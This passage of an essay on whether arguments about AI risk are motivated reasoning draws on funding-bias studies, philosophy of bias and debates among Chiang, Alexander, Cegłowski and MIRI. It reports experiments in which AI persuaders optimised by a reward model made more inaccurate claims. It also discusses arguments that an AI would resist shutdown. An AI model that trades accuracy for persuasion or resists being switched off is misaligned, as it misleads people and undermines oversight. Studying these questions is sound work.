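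Part of the difference between sponsored and independent studies may come from the choice of drugs rather than bias, since a company has good reason to fund trials of drugs it expects to work. Comparing trials of the same treatment helps to separate these explanations. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials, grouped into 264 meta-analyses, each combining trials that ask much the same question. They found no statistically significant link overall between commercial funding and the size of the estimated benefit.

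The result was different in the studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial. Trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the effect of treatment by 12% on average, with a margin of error from 3% to 21%. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they say that other researchers need to confirm it. If they do, whether the payer can shape the research matters more than who the payer is. A grant to someone who writes what she likes would then be less worrying than a smaller fee for a report that the client edits.

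It is becoming harder to compare trials with and without industry funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and effect size in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, so the comparison group was small.

Differences in nutrition research can be larger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times as high when the drink's manufacturer had funded the work as when industry had paid nothing. Among studies that gave people the drinks and measured the effect, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while 7 of the other 19 did.

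When a source almost always reports good news, its good news can't be very informative. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives figures for 303 highly cited trials that industry alone had funded. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of them, or 92%. The rules of probability set a limit on what a reader can learn from hearing that one more such trial came out well:

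confidence after ≤ confidence before ÷ probability of a favourable result

Suppose she is 50% confident that a drug works and regards its trial as typical of this group. If she hears only that the result favoured the sponsor, she should be at most about 54% confident (0.50 ÷ 0.92). An unfavourable result could move her much further down. Highly cited trials aren't a fair sample of all trials, since successful ones probably attract more citations. A reader who opens the paper will also learn far more from the data than from the verdict. But the limit applies to any source with a predictable verdict. If an institute has called AI dangerous in 92% of its reports, or safe in 92% of them, she learns little from hearing that another report reached the same verdict.

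### When persuasion is the target

An author who only wants to persuade may have fewer constraints than researchers running a sponsored trial, whose results still depend partly on what happens to the patients. Researchers can study this kind of advocacy with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can have the models write thousands of arguments and change one instruction at a time.

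In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The models held typed conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with the position before and after. An AI fact-checker with web access then assessed 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

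The most effective of eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. But with the most persuasive models, this strategy also made claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it used this strategy, compared with 78% when it used others.

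The researchers also trained a *reward model*, a second AI system that predicted how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. In one experiment, the first system wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This is much like what an advocate does when trying a dozen arguments and presenting whichever works best on an audience. The table compares the reward model with three other changes.

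| Change | Effect on how far opinions shifted | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (open-source models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
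| Telling a model to use made-up information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

Deliberate fabrication didn't persuade people any better (last row), which suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasiveness and not its cause. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. More claims persuaded people more, and the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce a larger share of false ones. In the most persuasive combinations, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That is roughly seven false claims instead of one, and about three times as many true ones.

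Every model in these conversations was instructed to persuade, so the results compare stronger advocates with weaker ones, not with inquirers. The results also concern the accuracy of individual claims, and nobody could score whether the political positions were right.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

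The AI systems' advantage over debaters seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a debater's messages, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

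The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they ended up with only four or five. They still matched the slowed-down AI, which made 12, so people evidently get something else from a human debater's messages.

The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt he had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. So an author who revises an essay until test readers find it convincing may get no warning when a revision makes it less accurate.

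Participants talked with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of them again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Someone who reads essays about AI for years may be harder to mislead, because she has time to look things up, or easier, because she reads similar arguments over and over.

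### Do readers discount too much?

People who can't tell true claims from false ones may still react strongly to information about who made them. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American students, and then 199 adults from a more varied sample, one-sentence scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a criticism of the research or of the scientist. For the foot powder, the criticism might be that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for over eight years.

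Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating towards opposition.

| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
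| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and neither were the effects in the last two rows. A conflict of interest therefore did about as much damage as a flaw in the study.

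The participants' reaction to the consultant looks too strong compared with the evidence from medicine. If a funder's influence typically exaggerates an effect by something like 12%, most of the effect is still there, whereas a study without a control group gives hardly any reason to believe that foot powder prevents cancer. But the participants may have reacted correctly to the consultant and too weakly to the missing control group. We can't tell from the ratings which reaction was wrong.

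The experiment also can't show whether participants committed the genetic fallacy. They did if the conflict of interest made them think the claim less likely than if they had never heard from the scientist. Barnes and colleagues didn't measure how likely participants thought the claim was before hearing from the scientist. The one average they report for a claim on its own is 3.03, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Adding 0.6 gives a roughly neutral rating of about 3.6. So participants may only have withdrawn the trust they had placed in the scientist, which would not be a fallacy.

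The last two rows show a clearer problem. Criticizing a scientist as careless or badly trained had almost no effect, even though such a scientist is also more likely to make mistakes that a reader can't see. People who ask only about an author's motives will miss errors by honest but incompetent authors.

The claims were invented or unfamiliar, and participants had no research to inspect, so the results apply to people who depend on a scientist's word. They don't show whether someone who had checked an argument about AI would stop agreeing with it after learning about its author. They also don't show whether learning that the author had always held his conclusion would affect her as much as learning that a company had paid him.

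### Does a second advocate help?

Courts rely on opposing advocates to expose each other's errors and omissions. The debating tournaments partly test whether this works, because each debater spent about an hour hearing arguments for both sides. Afterwards, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed from about 7 points to 5 and the gap in confidence had widened slightly, but neither change was statistically clear. With this many debaters, Schwardmann and colleagues had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so they could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

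On average, the debaters could name 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. Hearing both sides also seems to have reduced a different bias. The debaters' factual beliefs leaned towards their own politics by 4.6 points before the debates and by only 1.4 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues think this bias shrank because the debate kept reinforcing the assigned position, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics. If so, hearing the other side reduces bias less in people who are still defending their own.

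Most people who read about AI aren't debating anyone, so it would be more useful to know how debates affect a neutral audience. The adjudicators heard both sides and had neither to defend, but the researchers asked them about the facts only before the debates. The earlier research that Schwardmann and colleagues cite is mixed. Exposure to opposing views hardened people's existing views in laboratory experiments and on Twitter. In another study, news from the other political side reduced hostility towards it. Prompts to consider the other side have also led people to make more balanced arguments.

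The persuasion experiments suggest another difficulty, although each conversation involved only one persuader. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, two advocates will balance each other only when they can make about the same number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with access to the most capable AI could beat a rival with a stronger case. Hearing from both sides may therefore not protect a reader from being misled if she hears one short essay about the dangers of AI and ten about its safety, or the reverse.

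### From drugs and debates to the future of AI

The effect found in debaters probably runs in the same direction for people who write about AI, because it appeared across many political topics and among people who were good at arguing. Its size is much less certain, because it varied so much from one motion to another. Unlike the debaters, writers on AI choose their own side, often after reading about the subject, and may defend it for years. Long commitment could strengthen the effect, but some of these writers know far more about the facts than a student with 15 minutes to prepare, which could weaken it.

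The medical figures are harder to apply to essays about AI. Lundh and colleagues could count favourable results because trials have a standard form and usually name their funders, but essays have no standard form and many don't say who supported the author. A trial's design also limits what a sponsor can do with the results, whereas an essayist can change his question, comparisons and definitions at any time before publication. A committed author may therefore have more room to distort his conclusions than a drug company, though he may also have much less to gain.

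The greatest obstacle is that nobody can yet check most of the conclusions, and even waiting may not help much. Suppose a pessimist gives a catastrophe before 2050 a 20% chance and an optimist gives it 1%. If none has happened by 2050, the pessimist will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the optimist 99%. The likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 80, or about 1.24, so someone who had trusted them equally should then be only 55% confident that the optimist had the better estimate. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 20 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. The difficulty is that there is only one outcome to observe, whereas drug researchers can repeat a trial on thousands of patients.

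Researchers can score some of the premises sooner. They can test whether present AI systems resist correction, which bears on R3, and count how often companies fix faults that have become visible, which bears on O3. They could also fact-check essays by committed and uncommitted authors, much as Hackenburg and colleagues checked conversations, to see which group makes more errors in describing this evidence. Fact-checking would catch false statements but not misleading comparisons or omitted experiments, which resemble the choices that standard checks miss in sponsored trials. It also wouldn't test the step from present systems to much more capable ones, where authors have the most freedom and little can be checked.

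## How can the charge be shown, and does it apply to whoever makes it?

Arguments built to defend a prior conclusion may be worse than others on average, but a reader can use this fact only if she can tell which arguments those are. Critics who accuse an author of starting from his conclusion often have evidence only for a much weaker claim. They may also have formed their own beliefs about AI in the same way.

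### Motive, order and insensitivity

The charge usually combines three claims about an author: that he had a *motive* for wanting the conclusion, that he held it before he had his present reasons, and that he was *insensitive* to reasons, so that he would have argued for it even if his reasons had been poor. Any of these can be true without the others. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a motive for thinking AI safe, but she may have reached that view by testing systems and may be ready to change her mind. The woman adding up odd numbers held her conclusion before she could prove it, but she wasn't insensitive to reasons. A student in a debating tournament will argue for her assigned side whatever she thinks of the reasons, though she may have no stake in it and no earlier opinion about it.

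If an author would have supported his conclusion whatever the evidence showed, his support gives a reader who hasn't checked the argument no reason to believe it. A motive or an early belief matters to that reader mainly because it makes this kind of insensitivity to evidence more likely.

She also needs to know how easily he could have made a bad case look good. Both points are part of one counterfactual test: had the conclusion been false, would this person have produced an equally convincing case? In numbers, the test compares two products:

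likelihood ratio = (chance he argues for it if true × chance his case convinces if true) ÷ (chance he argues for it if false × chance his case convinces if false)

The table uses invented numbers and a reader who starts at 50%.

| Author | Argues for it if true / if false | Case convinces if true / if false | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquirer | 80% / 20% | 90% / 60% | 6 | 86% |
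| Advocate | 100% / 100% | 90% / 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Advocate who can make anything convincing | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% | 1 | 50% |

Insensitivity does most of the damage here, but only the advocate in the last row gives her no evidence at all.

An honest author can fail the test too. Even if advanced AI is going to turn out safe, today's systems might look much as they do now, and an honest author who studied them might write the same worried essay. The fault would then lie in the evidence rather than the author. The test is therefore better applied to one premise at a time. For R3, the reader can ask whether experiments on correcting AI systems would have come out differently if the premise were false, and whether this author would have reported those results.

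### Records that bear on the charge

A critic can't observe what an author would have argued if the facts had been different, so he has to look for records of how the author responds to reasons against his view. The published essay is weak evidence of this because it has been tidied up for readers. Other records are more useful, and they are listed below roughly from most to least useful.

The best evidence for the charge is a contract that fixes the conclusion. A contract that lets the client suppress unwelcome reports is nearly as good, even if the consultant is honest, because readers will see only the reports that pleased the client. Ballantyne (2015) mentions a similar case in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, where a juror who knows that a lawyer has picked experts to suit her side may discount what an expert says without thinking that he is biased. Payment without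 control over the conclusion or its publication is much weaker evidence.

The next evidence to check is the author's drafts and earlier statements, especially statements about what would change his mind. Suppose an optimist wrote that he would start worrying if a system hid its faults from its developers, and when one does, he replies that he meant a different kind of fault. Or suppose a pessimist said he would relax if systems accepted correction in a certain test, and when they do, he asks for a harder one. Either reply may be a fair clarification the first time, but by the fourth it is good evidence that nothing would have changed his mind. Drafts can also show when each reason appeared, which matters when someone keeps a belief after losing a reason for it. If the first draft gave five reasons, losing one needn't make much difference. But if each new reason appeared only after a critic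 had refuted the last, the belief probably never rested on any of them.

A concession can count against the charge, but only if the author gives up something that matters to the case. Admitting a small weakness makes an advocate look fair, so advocates do it too. An author who gives up O2 and then says he is less confident of OC has done something an advocate would avoid.

When an author changes his mind against his own interests, it shows that something else once moved him. It is weaker evidence about his present argument, because a convert can become as fixed in the new view as he was in the old one. It can also be hard to tell where his interests lie, since someone who resigns from a well-paid job to warn about AI may gain an audience by doing so.

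Independent rediscovery may be the best evidence for the author's argument, though it is the weakest evidence about the author himself. If people who would much prefer R3 to be false work it out for themselves, the author's fears can't fully explain why anyone finds it plausible. Their agreement counts only if they didn't get the idea from him, and it counts for less if a hundred others with the same preference considered R3 and rejected it.

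### Why a motive proves so little

Critics most often cite a motive as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than any of these. As Scott Alexander explained in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a critic can find a bias to explain opinions on either side, or invent one if none can be found. He is a well-off straight white man, so a liberal could dismiss his conservative opinions as self-serving. He is also an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a conservative could dismiss his liberal ones. People might favour moon colonies because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose them because they dislike technology.

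People who argue about AI also have many motives. A researcher who warns about it may enjoy feeling important, but she may also badly want the cures for disease it could bring. Listing her motives won't show which was strongest, or whether any of them affected her conclusion.

People also mainly notice the biases that work against them. Alexander cites an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched a video about the conflict that its makers had tried to keep neutral. Each group thought the video favoured the other side.

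It isn't clear who should count as biased. When a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more at stake, so we might trust her less. But when King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion because he has more at stake. The person most affected may be both more biased and better informed. Alexander found no principle for deciding which matters more, and expects people to pick whichever answer helps their side. The same problem arises with employees of AI companies, who may know the systems better than outsiders and also profit from them.

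Alexander still thinks it fair to mention a bias in a few circumstances. The bias may be surprising, as when someone learns that a drug's maker ran the study showing that it works. The critic may be able to measure the bias or suggest a less biased source. A trusted friend may also raise it in private. These are sensible rules for conversation, but not all of them help to show insensitivity. Alexander's example of a measured bias is a profession in which 90% of members belong to one party. That would show which way the members lean, but not whether they would have reported the same findings from different data. A less biased source on AI may be hard to find, because many people who know the systems well earn their living by building them or warning about them.

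One commenter proposed that anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should also name a specific source the opponent may have missed, because the opponent can read a source but can't act on being told that his upbringing shaped his views.

### When can a critic call someone else biased?

Ballantyne examined four ways of justifying the claim that an opponent is biased. The crudest is to reason that I am right and my opponent is wrong, and that only bias can explain his mistake because he is as clever and well informed as I am. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more. Sometimes the evidence is so strong that rejecting it does suggest bias, as with well-informed members of the Flat Earth Society, but few of the disagreements people care about are so one-sided.

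A critic can make a stronger case by pointing to something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you discover that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. So the critic needs to know of a distorting influence and of nothing that counteracts it. An AI researcher's stake in her company is a distorting influence, and a habit of publishing results that embarrass the company might counteract it.

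The remaining method is to argue that one side must be biased and that it is the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he sometimes discounts colleagues who disagree with him, partly because he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many of them. He admitted that this risks making him sound "like a bit of a jerk".

Ballantyne objects that people are bad at making this comparison. They commonly see more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. They may remember how hard they tried to be fair and take this as proof that they succeeded. In some experiments, observers read or heard other people's accounts of their own thoughts. The observers believed the accounts but still thought those people were more biased than themselves.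 Disagreement also leads people to accuse others of bias. American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq, for example, attributed more self-interest to the US president than supporters did.

Ballantyne compares the critic to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while she still feels lucid, so she can't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right to her. She needs an oxygen detector, or some other check that altitude doesn't affect. Likewise, a critic who knows about the blind spot needs evidence of her own fairness that doesn't come from introspection. She can use the same kinds of records that bear on an author's insensitivity, such as what she once said would change her mind about AI and what she did when it happened.

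### Does the doubt spread to everything?

Few people could pass such a check on every belief, and most beliefs have some embarrassing cause. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth depends on the world. Harvard students tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. He was disturbed that he apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

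People who became worried about AI because their friends were worried, or relaxed about it because their colleagues were, are in a similar position. But if such a cause is enough to undermine a belief, it undermines almost every belief, including the critic's belief that her opponent is biased, since she also got that from somewhere. Pasnau (2020) thinks that bias strengthens the sceptical threat from disagreement and makes it harder to see a way out.

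White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case, in which he believes a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a reason for it, like the clunking noise that worried the driver, whereas Cohen's choice of university is only a cause.

White argued that such causes are worrying only when they point to something else, mainly disagreement. He thought Cohen should be troubled that equally able philosophers at Harvard think he is wrong. White also distrusted the demand that people find independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning. Sceptics have long made the same demand, and nobody can meet it for all their beliefs at once, so he concluded that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their reasoning without such grounds.

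Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defends a middle position. She imagines an experiment in which you and the other participants watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. You find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone who received them came to believe what they suggested, but they won't tell you which group you were in.

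You can't dismiss the message by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to escape the cues. The experimenter also believes she escaped such cues, but she needn't worry, because it is merely possible that she was manipulated, as it is for anyone. You have specific evidence that you quite likely were. Vavova puts the chance at 50%, and it could be higher. If only half the people without cues found the data convincing, two thirds of the convinced participants had received cues.

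Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means the reason doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being irrational or unreliable as well as being wrong. Irrelevant influences affect everyone's beliefs, but not everyone has good reason to think that a particular influence led them astray, so the principle doesn't cast doubt on every belief.

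Vavova contrasts this with the principle White attacked, which would make people revise any belief unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. Suppose everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction. Setting it aside would leave him nothing with which to judge his own reliability. The principle White attacked would then require him to doubt everything, while Vavova's would not require him to revise any belief. Her principle also doesn't address whether we might all be brains in vats, and she is content with that because she set out to explain ordinary errors.

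She also rejects White's view that the worry is really about disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but people who found out about the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt the opinion. She seems right, though this makes little difference to the debate about AI, where disagreement is easy to find.

Cohen himself probably should have been less confident. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. A bad influence was therefore at work somewhere, and he had no independent reason to think it was at Harvard. He would have had one if, say, Harvard's leading professor had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, since students are more likely to follow a charismatic teacher uncritically.

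Someone who accepts the risk specimen because her friends do can ask the same question. She has to set aside RC and the premises for it, and consider whether her friends are more or less likely than the optimists to be wrong about such things. If the two groups seem equally careful and well informed, she should become less sure. If she knows her friends shun anyone who disagrees, while the optimists argue openly among themselves, she should become even less sure. An optimist should ask the same about his colleagues. Vavova doesn't claim these questions are easy, and her principle doesn't determine how much anyone should revise. It also doesn't require anyone to revise well-checked beliefs, such as the theorem about odd numbers.

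Sometimes it is unclear whether an influence did any harm. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls some of these situations *gray cases* and argues that irrelevant influences can matter even when they don't defeat a belief. Such influences may be a reason to investigate further.

### Explaining critics of AI without refuting them

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, including Joshua May, try to explain a belief by its motives without treating the explanation as a refutation. They begin by discounting the predictions of AI executives, who gain if people believe them. Then they argue that many academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their work and status. Professors have to redesign courses around machine-written essays, and freelance writers are losing commissions. They think opposing AI also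 signals loyalty to one's friends, and that people who defend it invite attack.

Kumar and colleagues say that none of this refutes the critics, who also know the institutions that AI may be damaging. Only the critics' arguments can show whether their position sharpens or distorts their view, so the essay turns to those arguments. Critics say that using chatbots does serious environmental harm. Kumar and colleagues reply that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year, roughly 1,300 times as much. They take the projected growth of data centres more seriously, but think it could turn out either way. They are less certain about the charge that AI companies stole the work they used for training, though they think people give it too much credit.

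Their case against the environmental argument rests on the figures, and it would be just as strong if every critic were impartial. The account of the critics' motives explains why a weak argument might spread, and it may prompt a reader to check an argument her friends repeat.

At one point, though, the essay does offer evidence of insensitivity. Data centres existed for decades, but complaints about their environmental effects rose sharply only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues infer that critics took up climate change as another argument against AI. The industry's growth would also explain the timing, since people have more reason to complain when companies are building many more data centres. To tell these explanations apart, someone could check whether the same critics complained about other industries growing as fast.

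The four authors describe the essay as an adversarial collaboration, and their views range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. People with different biases can catch one another's mistakes, though they are less likely to catch a bias they all share, perhaps from working in universities. Most of the arguments the authors criticise do not predict a catastrophe, and they list human extinction among the dangers that deserve to be taken more seriously.

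### Should both sides get the same discount?

If a reader discounts the arguments of executives and their critics equally because both have motives, her conclusion depends on how large the discount is and where she started. Suppose she starts at even odds that AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe. Taken at face value, the arguments on one side double her odds three times, and those on the other side halve them once. That is a net two doublings, which brings her to odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. If she gives both sides' arguments half their strength, the net is one doubling, and her confidence is 67%. If she ignores both sides, she goes back to 50%.

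But a reader who started at 5% and ignored both sides would go back to 5%. Ignoring everybody therefore favours whatever she believed before she listened, and that belief also came from somewhere, perhaps from films or a confident relative.

However much a reader discounts the two arguments, she still knows that they can't both be sound, and she can still rely on whatever she has checked herself, such as an experiment whose methods and results she understands.

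It would be right to discount both sides' arguments equally if both sides were equally insensitive to reasons, had searched equally hard for arguments and had made their mistakes equally hard to find, but there is no particular reason to expect this. When two drivers accuse each other of lying about a collision, one of them may be telling the truth. *Bias Defended*, a reply to critics in a journal on scepticism, argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. That seems correct, but because of the bias blind spot, people on both sides will tend to think they are the unbiased ones.

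A reader who discounts one side more heavily therefore needs a reason that someone on that side could recognise, such as a contract or a broken promise to reconsider. The choice can matter a great deal, since in the example ignoring only the reassuring arguments would raise her confidence from 80% to 89%, while ignoring only the worrying ones would lower it to 33%. She should also apply the discount only to the people her evidence concerns. If one institute lets its funder block reports, she has reason to distrust that institute's reports, but not those of everyone who agrees with them.

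## Were the arguments for AI risk built to defend a prior conclusion?

Anyone who discounts one side's arguments more heavily needs evidence about that side, and critics of AI risk arguments have offered a good deal. Some trace the arguments to the ideology of the people who make them. Others say that AI companies advertise danger because doing so makes their products look powerful or leads to rules that hurt smaller rivals. A milder criticism, which accuses nobody of bad faith, is that worried people join the field and write essays, while unworried people work on other things.

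### Did technologists imagine AI in their own image?

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) traces the fear of AI to the culture of technology companies. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries and that ends up covering the whole earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because they already know startups that behave the same way, pursuing growth single-mindedly and trying to destroy their competitors. Most adults have what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The strawberry picker lacks it, and so do corporations, because markets don't reward their managers for using it.

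Chiang also considered a more cynical explanation, that large technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from what the companies do with users' data. He rejected it because, if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" and that technologists had wrongly assumed intelligent machines would share their own character.

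Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that anyone can tell a story like this about any belief. For example, one could say that physicists imagined stars that suck in everything around them because Einstein's fame helped science departments suck up money from the humanities, yet black holes exist. Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. Philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Alexander compared this to global warming, which Hollywood celebrities talk about too, though nobody thinks Hollywood's misconduct is evidence about carbon dioxide.

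Several commenters on Alexander's post thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was mainly using AI to attack capitalism. That is a fair reading of most of the essay. But Chiang did say that fears about AI don't reflect a real threat, and his explanation of where those fears came from can't establish that.

Chiang gives one reason that is about AI itself. He says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody can follow. If that is right, R3 has no more support than its opposite. The usual answer is that a system with almost any goal, including proving theorems, will achieve more of it if it keeps running, so resistance to being switched off doesn't require a startup founder's temperament.

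His comparison may even help the other side. Alexander points out that the people at Facebook know users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation made up entirely of people can pursue a narrow goal that few of them would endorse, it is easier to believe that a machine could.

### The view from outside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), that people should distrust AI risk arguments even when they can't find anything wrong with them. His target was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he described its case with some care before attacking it. In his summary, minds are made of ordinary matter, minds far cleverer than ours are possible, and computers can still become much faster. An artificial mind would work at electronic speed and would want to improve itself, so its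 abilities could go from human-level to overwhelming very quickly.

Cegłowski first made eleven objections to the arguments for AI risk themselves. He argued, for example, that nobody can define intelligence well enough to say that it can be maximised. He also argued that intelligence doesn't always bring control over others, since even Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a cat carrier. And he argued that a very intelligent machine might have no ambition to do much, since the cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing video games.

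He then asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes who come to the door and explain that a UFO is on its way. After an hour their case seems unanswerable. A listener who takes the *inside view* assesses their arguments, while one who takes the *outside view* ignores the arguments and notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski thought that fear of superintelligence looked like a religion from the outside, with an all-powerful being, an urgent mission, a need for money and, by his count, four routes to immortality. He compared believers to children in a tent who are frightened by their own shadows. He also cited Alexander's account of being unable to resist cranks, and said that he was just as easy to persuade as Alexander.

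The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). On the merits, it replied that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. It accepted that developers might be able to build systems with limited goals, but thought this would take work because a goal to maximise is easier to specify than laziness.

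MIRI accepted the outside-view argument that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea. But many people had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. An objection is useful if it works better against false claims than against true ones. You can mock a clown as easily for saying that 2 + 2 = 4 as for saying that 2 + 2 = 5, but you can derive a contradiction only from the second claim.

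Each side is right about a different kind of reader. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in a hundred alarming claims like this is true, so a reader starts with 1% confidence. If she is good at checking arguments, she might find no flaw in 90% of the arguments for true claims and only 5% of the arguments for false ones. When she finds no flaw, her confidence should rise to about 15%, which is serious if the claim is about the end of humanity. But if she is as persuadable as Cegłowski says he is, and finds no flaw in 80% of the arguments for false claims, her confidence should rise only to about 1.1%. The resemblance to a religion affects her starting confidence, but how much an argument should change it depends on how well she can check arguments.

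Her starting point also depends on which past claims she compares this one with. Cegłowski chose cults, but he could have chosen scientists who worried about a technology they were building, and his talk opens with some. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern, and they settled it by calculation. He thinks they could do so because the laws governing nuclear reactions were well understood, whereas our understanding of minds is about as advanced as alchemy. That is a good reason to doubt both confident predictions about AI and confident reassurance.

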